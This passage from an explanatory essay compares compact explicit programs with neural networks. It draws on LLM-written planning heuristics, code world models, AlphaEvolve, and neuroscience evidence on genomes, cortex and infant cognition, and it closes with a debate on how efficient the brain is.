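| Rovers | 28 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 33 | 38 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 73 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 51 | 28 | 59 |
| Total of 720 | 243 | 324 | 371 | 373 |

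R1's functions solved 130 more tasks than the standard heuristic in the same planner. In Spanner, R1's function gives each loose nut its own spanner and adds a large penalty if too few spanners are left, whereas the standard heuristics wrongly let one spanner tighten every nut. In Floortile, R1's function solved only four tasks, fewer than most of the standard heuristics.

All these planners used a plain greedy search, without the extra techniques that complete planners such as LAMA use, so the results don't show that R1's code would beat the best planners. They do test the estimates separately from those techniques, and Herd expected the estimates to need large networks. In this test, short pieces of explicit code did as well as a learned heuristic.

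R1's 25 functions cost about $0.77 per domain, or less than a cent for each of the 90 test tasks. If R1 needed about as much text to write a plan as to write a heuristic, the program would be cheaper than asking R1 for each plan once there were more than 25 tasks. Cheaper models gave weaker results. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about $0.09 per domain and solved 296 tasks. A version of R1 with 14 billion weights solved 214, fewer than the standard heuristic, and almost two thirds of the functions it wrote crashed on every training task.

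A mistake in a heuristic can slow the search down or make it run out of time, but it can't lead to an invalid plan, because the planner still checks every action against the rules. Heuristics are therefore a fairly safe use of AI-written code. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) used the same division of work for problems with numerical quantities. LLMs wrote its heuristics in the programming language Rust, and these matched leading planners in many cases.

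### Code world models for games

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write the rules of a game as a program, which they call a code world model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and records of five games played with random moves. It then wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, apply a move and determine who has won.

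The system turned every recorded move into a test of the code. Whenever a test failed, it sent Gemini the error and asked for a correction, up to 500 calls. A hand-written Monte Carlo tree search then used the finished program to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move. Its opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. The table gives the results of 200 matches in each of the five games in which both players can see everything.

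| Game | Average LLM calls to write the program | Program's wins | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 5 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 2.0 | 200 | 3 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | 2.4 | 182 | 0 |
| Modified chess | 5.2 | 200 | 189 |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | 200 | 200 |

The other 195 games of tic-tac-toe were draws. A player forfeited if it made an illegal move or took too long, and the system did not tell players which moves were legal. The results for backgammon and modified chess therefore reflect Gemini's knowledge of the legal moves more than strategy. Newer LLMs may well forfeit less often. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence that the program played well. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a similar score of 29–1 in Connect Four.

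Games with hidden information were harder. Gemini also had to write code that guesses what the player can't see, such as an opponent's cards. The approach did well in three of the five games. In Hand of War, a card game the team invented, the program won 68 games and lost 118, 50 of them by forfeit. Gin rummy has complicated scoring, and after 500 calls the code still predicted only about 75% of test moves correctly. The program beat Gemini at gin rummy only because Gemini forfeited nearly every game.

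The program can be much cheaper than the LLM it replaces. Writing it took two LLM calls, while an LLM that plays Connect Four with one call per move needs at least four calls to win a single game. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* reports that all its experiments cost about $2. The search simulates up to 420,000 moves for one Connect Four decision, but simple code can do this quickly.

Lehrach and colleagues also trained small networks inside the generated programs, for 10 million moves each. A network can choose a move faster than a search can, but in Connect Four these networks lost all 200 games against the search.

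The program's playing skill comes from the search, not from converting the network's skill into code. Gemini was a weak player, and the program contains only rules that Gemini had read. Such a program would be harder to write for a NetHack player who has not read the rules, or for traffic, where no text states what every driver will do. Lehrach and colleagues left games with images or free text to future work.

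### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has used LLMs to improve programs through thousands of small changes. Its first such system, FunSearch, appeared in *Nature* in January 2024, and a more general one, AlphaEvolve, followed in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve works. The system keeps a collection of programs. An LLM modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user usually provides, runs and scores the new versions. The system keeps the best for further changes, along with some programs that add variety, so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea.

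FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points on a grid with no three in a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. FunSearch also improved on a standard method for packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. In a test with 5,000 items, the standard method used 3.98% more bins than the theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's program used 0.68% more. FunSearch developed the program on items with the same mix of sizes as those in the test, so the program might do less well on other mixes.

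AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. DeepMind says a short scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company preferred this rule to one from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was readable and easier to debug. This is one of the clearest cases of AI-written code beating a learned network at a practical task, although DeepMind did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check the comparison.

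AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the code that trains Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. The AI-written code helped train the network but did not replace any part of it.

When a company runs a program constantly, a small saving on each run can justify a lot of effort in writing it. That effort includes human work as well as LLM calls. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer first has to supply instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results.

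Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the method does not depend on DeepMind's own models.

### Automatic tests and the lack of a vision program

All these programs had a fast automatic test. A planner can count solved tasks, a recorded game shows whether the code predicted the next position, and a computer can check that no three points lie in a line. An LLM can produce thousands of programs, but without such a test nobody can tell which is best.

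The test also has to measure the right thing. Gemini's backgammon code predicted over 99.9% of test moves correctly, and Lehrach and colleagues considered their programs about as good as the true rules. But in their detailed results, the backgammon program won only 15 of 200 games against the same search using the true rules. They don't explain this result, but a rare error in the code may matter a great deal if the search keeps running into it.

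There is no competitive program for recognising photographs, and the long tail of rare cases is a more likely reason than the need for a test. A computer can automatically score a new program on thousands of ImageNet's labelled pictures, and text compression has an equally clear score. An LLM could add rules for one rare case after another, but each would raise the score very little. It could instead write a program that learns from examples, but the best programs of that kind train networks.

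LLMs have written useful programs that do part of a vision task. ViperGPT (2023) answers questions about pictures by writing Python. To work out how many muffins each child in a picture can have if they share fairly, its program counts the muffins, counts the children and divides, but it relies on trained networks to find both in the picture. *CVEvolve* (2026) applies automatic program discovery to unstructured scientific data, which is closer to perception but still much narrower than arbitrary photographs.

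The best evidence for language comes from sorting text into a few fixed categories. In 2024 researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had an LLM write programs that label texts, for example as spam or not spam, instead of labelling each text itself. Their system, Alchemist, gave comparable or better results at about one five-hundredth of the cost. But words such as "subscribe" help a lot in identifying spam, and the system still used a statistical model to combine the programs' answers. Translating a novel or answering arbitrary questions would need far more knowledge.

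Nobody appears to have produced an explicit program for open-ended perception or language that competes with the best networks, either by extracting it from a network's weights or by having an LLM write it. This is moderate evidence for Herd's view of those tasks, but there seem to have been few serious attempts, and LLMs have become much better programmers since most of these studies. A direct test would be to give a system like AlphaEvolve the ImageNet photographs, forbid it to train or call a network, and measure how its program's accuracy changes as the limit on program size is raised.

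## What human and animal brains show

Nobody has written a compact program for open-ended vision or language, but the human genome is a compact set of instructions for building a brain that learns both. Brains therefore offer some support to each side, because the instructions are short but the network they build is enormous.

### The genome and the brain's wiring

DNA has four letters, worth two bits each, so the 3 billion letters of the human genome hold at most 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared this with the space needed to list every connection in the brain. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections, or synapses, each. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so the list needs

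10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Listing every connection in the human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even without the strength of each connection. Much of the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

An animal with a very small brain can have a genome large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection needs about 91,000 bits, and its genome has room for about 200 million. A mammal's genome is too small for such a table and can only contain rules for growing connections. These rules can be very short. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

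The wiring that a brain grows before it has any experience must therefore have a short description length, however many synapses it contains. An adult brain also stores what the animal has learned. Zador's examples show how innate wiring and learning combine. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, but still have to learn to tell individuals apart. Young rats form a mental map on their first trip outside the nest, and its contents depend on where they go. Nobody knows how many of the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits hold learned information, so the figure is a limit on what the wiring could store rather than a measurement of knowledge.

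Some animals are born with finished skills, which is better evidence for __RicG__. Spiders can hunt from birth and colts walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Each of these skills fits into a genome along with everything else the animal needs. But the animal can use the skill only after its genome has produced a network of neurons, so a short description does not imply a small or fast running system. Zador estimates that evolution's search for these genomes involved countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. He suggests that training an artificial network combines the roles of evolution and individual learning.

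### An artificial genome

Zador's group later tested how far an artificial network can shrink in this way. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, gave every unit in a network a short binary label. A second, much smaller network acted as the genome. It took the labels of two units and returned the weight of the connection between them:

weight from i to j = g(label of i, label of j)

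The team trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the large network's weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. The table shows how well the rebuilt networks did before any further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct when rebuilt | Correct with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
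| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. Compression this large shows that the number of weights can greatly overstate how much a network has learned. It shortens the network's description but doesn't reduce the computation per decision, because the rebuilt network has as many weights as before. The compressed form is also a network, and nobody can read it as a set of rules. Compression did more harm on the photographs than on the digits, as one would expect if photographs contain more to remember.

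Zador had hoped that compressing a network through a bottleneck would also help it learn quickly. In the photograph test, the rebuilt networks started with better scores but improved at the same rate as ordinary ones. A network rebuilt from the digit "genome" learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights. The results were better when the team used weights learned on small photographs as the starting point for recognising house numbers. The compressed weights worked as well as the full set and took up 92 times less space.

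### Ferrets with rerouted vision

If the genome can't list the brain's connections, a general learning procedure might fill in most of them. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, defended this idea in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He contrasted it with evolved modularity, the view that the mind consists of many inherited programs for particular jobs, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. He argued that people inherit only the learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. His main evidence included experiments on ferrets.

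Surgeons cut the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the part of the cortex that handles sound, in newborn ferrets. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eyes. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes later recordings from four of these animals as they viewed striped patterns at different angles. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons form an orderly map of angles. The rewired neurons were as selective for angle as those in the visual cortex of normal ferrets. Their map was less orderly, with 1.1 "pinwheels" (points around which the preferred angle rotates) per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in a normal visual cortex. The connections between the rewired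 neurons were partway between the usual auditory and visual patterns.

A second experiment tested whether the animals used these signals to see. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left for a light on the normal side and right for a sound. They then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the ferrets went left, treating it as a light. They could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals mostly stopped responding to lights shown to the rewired side but still responded to sounds.

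Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but dispute the usual conclusion. They argue that the behaviour doesn't show that the animals used the new map, because detecting a light does not require neurons that respond to particular angles. They also think the auditory and visual areas have similar circuits from the start and apply a similar basic operation to whatever signals arrive. The stripe test weakens their first point a little, because it required more than noticing a light. Their second point is hard to distinguish from a modest version of Cannell's view, since a circuit that can process either sound or light is a general one. The ferret results are good evidence that a brain can reuse one inherited design for different senses. They don't show that the cortex starts out blank, and the less orderly map suggests that it doesn't, although Cannell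 points out that the surgery may also have done some damage.

### What infants expect of objects

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has argued that infants begin with core knowledge, a small set of expectations about objects, people, number and space. Since infants can't describe what they expect, researchers measure how long they look at an event. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen, which either stopped when it reached the box or swung through the full half-circle, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible full swing, even though they had seen that movement many times.

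Baillargeon later found a similar effect in some infants aged three and a half months. Critics replied that infants may simply prefer to watch the full swing because it has more movement. By five months, a baby has spent perhaps 1,400 hours awake, which is plenty of time to learn. Some expectations seem to develop after birth. When a rod moved behind a block that hid its middle, four-month-olds behaved as if they saw one rod, but newborns in a similar test behaved as if they saw two pieces.

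Newly hatched chicks provide stronger evidence because researchers can control everything they see. In a 2011 study by Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara, chicks grew up with a single object and never saw anything hide it. When the object disappeared, they preferred to search behind a screen large enough to conceal it rather than one that was too small. This preference is hard to explain by learning.

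Networks can nevertheless learn similar expectations from video. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind described PLATO, which learned from as little as 28 hours of simple animated scenes. Its prediction error, used as a measure of surprise, then rose when objects vanished or passed through each other, but only if its designers had it represent each object separately. In 2025 a team at Meta reported that V-JEPA, a network with no built-in representation of objects, picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on one standard test after training on ordinary footage. A version trained on just a week of video still did better than chance. Core knowledge may therefore save an animal time, but it may not have to come from evolution or a programmer.

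### Planning in a small board game

Herd thought people plan by searching through possible actions, while large networks estimate which ones are promising. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, tested a simpler account. Their participants played four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns, where a piece can go on any empty square. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to memorise.

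The researchers wrote a program to imitate people's moves. Its heuristic counts a few patterns, such as two or three pieces in a potential line of four, and adds a bonus for central squares. In simplified form,

value = centre bonus + Σ wᵢ · (own patterns of type i − opponent's patterns of type i) + noise

Suppose a pair is worth 1 and a three is worth 3. A player with one three and two pairs, facing an opponent with four pairs, scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, leaving aside the other terms. The program explores the most promising line of play first, drops moves that look much worse than the best one, and stops after a random number of steps. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as people do. The team adjusted the weights and the amount of search to match each player's choices as closely as possible.

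With practice, players searched further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns. Data from more than a million users of a phone app also showed that more skilled players searched further ahead. In the fitted model, experienced players typically searched about five moves ahead.

The study supports Herd's division of planning into search and estimates. It also supports __RicG__, because the estimates that best described people came from a short formula. However, a formula can predict a person's moves without being what the brain computes, and this one leaves out the visual skill of finding the patterns on the board. It also left some regular behaviour unexplained. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, researchers trained networks on almost 11 million games and found moves that the networks predicted better than the formula did. From those cases, they added three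 rules to the model, including one for openings and others for the end of the game.

People search less when a game is new. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, a 2026 study of 121 mostly unfamiliar games, found that a model with very few simulated moves and no deep search described beginners well.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, note that psychologists have long disputed whether expertise comes mainly from search or from recognising patterns, and that four-in-a-row is relatively simple. Estimates suggest that chess masters store tens of thousands of patterns, far more than the handful in this model. Everyday planning is even less like four-in-a-row, because a person deciding how to repair a friendship has no list of legal moves. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, said in a news release republished by SciTechDaily that connecting laboratory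 planning to real life was crucial.

### Learning a character from one example

The best case for explicit programs in human perception comes from handwriting. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which represents a written character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies how many strokes there are, which simple movements make up each one and where the strokes meet. If ψ is the program, θ one particular way of carrying it out and I the resulting picture, then

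P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) · P(θ | ψ) · P(I | θ)

The first factor is higher for characters built from common strokes, the second allows for an unsteady hand, and the third measures how well the drawing matches the picture. BPL is given one picture of a new character, searches for the programs most likely to have produced it, and then checks which of 20 other pictures those programs explain best. It learned the probabilities from 30 alphabets, including recordings of people's pen movements.

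On characters from unfamiliar alphabets, BPL chose wrongly 3.3% of the time, people 4.5%, and the best network in the study 8.0%. That network had learned to judge whether two pictures show the same character. BPL could also draw new versions of a character. Judges who had to tell these from human drawings were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Networks have since caught up on the choice among 20 pictures. In 2017, a network that looks back and forth between two pictures reached an error of 1.5%, but it was trained on more characters than BPL. A 2019 review by Lake and his co-authors found that a popular type of network still had an error of 13.7% with BPL's original training set. When training covered only five alphabets, BPL's error rose to about 4%, while that of ordinary networks was more than 20%. Networks took longer to improve at drawing. *Diffusion Models as Artists*,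 a 2023 study, found that image generators working from one example had begun to close the gap with people, but their drawings were still less original and recognisable.

BPL did better than networks when examples were scarce, but networks overtook it on one test when they had more. BPL is a hybrid in which people wrote the structure of the programs and the system learned the numerical values. People could write that structure because they know that characters are made of pen strokes. No comparable structure exists for a photograph of a dog in long grass, and nobody has extended BPL to ordinary photographs with similar success.

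### Vision networks and the visual cortex

Cannell also argued that trained networks develop features like those in the corresponding parts of the cortex, and there was good evidence for this at the time. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and others recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing, while the animals looked at pictures of objects. For each of various computer models, they tried to predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the model's features. Models that named the objects more accurately also predicted the responses better. The best network explained about half of the predictable variation, much more than hand-designed features such as SIFT, although nobody had trained its features to imitate a brain.

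The relation has weakened since then. A 2023 study by Drew Linsley and others found that the most accurate recent networks predicted activity in the same area less well than some older ones. In 2024, Colin Conwell and others compared more than 200 models and found that networks with very different designs predicted human brain activity about equally well. A high score therefore can't show that a network works the same way as the cortex. Jeffrey Bowers and his co-authors had already argued in 2022 that two systems can respond similarly to the same pictures for different reasons, and that networks fail to reproduce many results from psychological experiments on vision.

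The early match still suggests that some learned features suit object recognition, since two very different processes produced them. But the cortex and the models that matched it best are both large networks, so the comparison can't show whether a compact program could do the same job.

### How much more efficient could a mind be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superintelligent machines to wipe out humanity, thinks minds could be far more efficient than ours. In one version of his scenario, an AI rewrites its own source code and greatly increases its intelligence without better hardware. Cannell (2023) replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that the brain is already close to practical limits, which would leave little room for such a leap. The dispute is about both hardware (how much energy a basic operation takes) and algorithms (how many operations and examples it takes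 to learn and use a skill).

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, the Landauer limit:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Yudkowsky argued that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the limit, because neurons must pump thousands of ions across their membranes to be ready for the next signal. Cannell answered that a synapse does something closer to an approximate multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a bit, and that sending signals between neurons takes energy too. He also noted that chipmakers are approaching the limits of miniaturisation while the brain still has an advantage.

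The thermodynamic limit alone can't settle how much energy the brain wastes. As a rough calculation, if 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on one signal per second, a 20-watt brain spends 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, or about 70 million times the minimum for one bit. How much of that is waste depends on how many bits of work each signal does and the least energy any device would need to do that work. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, disputed Cannell's answer on the least energy needed, arguing that his minimum for sending a signal along a wire is not a law of physics.

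Other readers thought energy mattered less than Cannell assumed. A company can build a computer the size of a factory and connect it to a power station, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. One commenter repeated a comparison with birds, which may use less energy per mile than a jet but can't match its speed or carry its passengers. This is a strong objection to Cannell's reassurance about powerful AI, but it doesn't support the case for compact programs, since a factory full of processors could run a very large network.

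Cannell attributes to Yudkowsky the view that the mind is a "kludgy mess of spaghetti-code". Yudkowsky himself wrote that the brain's software would not reach even 1% of the theoretical maximum efficiency, even without counting low-level differences such as neurons' imprecision and their reliance on parallel processing. Cannell thinks the brain's main algorithm is a general form of learning that AI researchers have largely rediscovered, and that the rest is a matter of scale. He estimated that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in 30 years, and noted that networks trained with a similar number of operations had captured much of human intelligence.

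That comparison does not show that either system is near a limit, because both could be wasteful. Cannell's own figures suggest that networks were wasteful. He estimated that GPT-3 trained on about 50 lifetimes' worth of experience and GPT-4 on perhaps 1,000. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012. If training methods can improve that quickly, the brain's method may not be the best possible either.

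Yudkowsky's side is weak in a different way, because its examples all come from narrow tasks. Code does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the brain's effort, and Stockfish, with its explicit search and small network, plays far better chess than any person. Nobody has shown a similar gain for understanding a street scene or a conversation. The brain's parts are slow and imprecise, which is a reason to expect that other algorithms would suit a computer better. But we can't infer from this how much better they would be, or whether they would be explicit programs or other networks.

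Cannell also expects AI to remain brain-like, because training an LLM on human writing is a form of distillation from human minds. He points out that LLMs share human weaknesses such as susceptibility to flattery and difficulty with multiplication. But text doesn't record how people's brains produced it. When Claude explained how it had added two numbers, it described the method children learn at school, although its network had computed the sum by a different method. The argument also applies only to systems that learn from people, and AlphaZero and GIGAFLOW learned to play chess and to drive without human examples.
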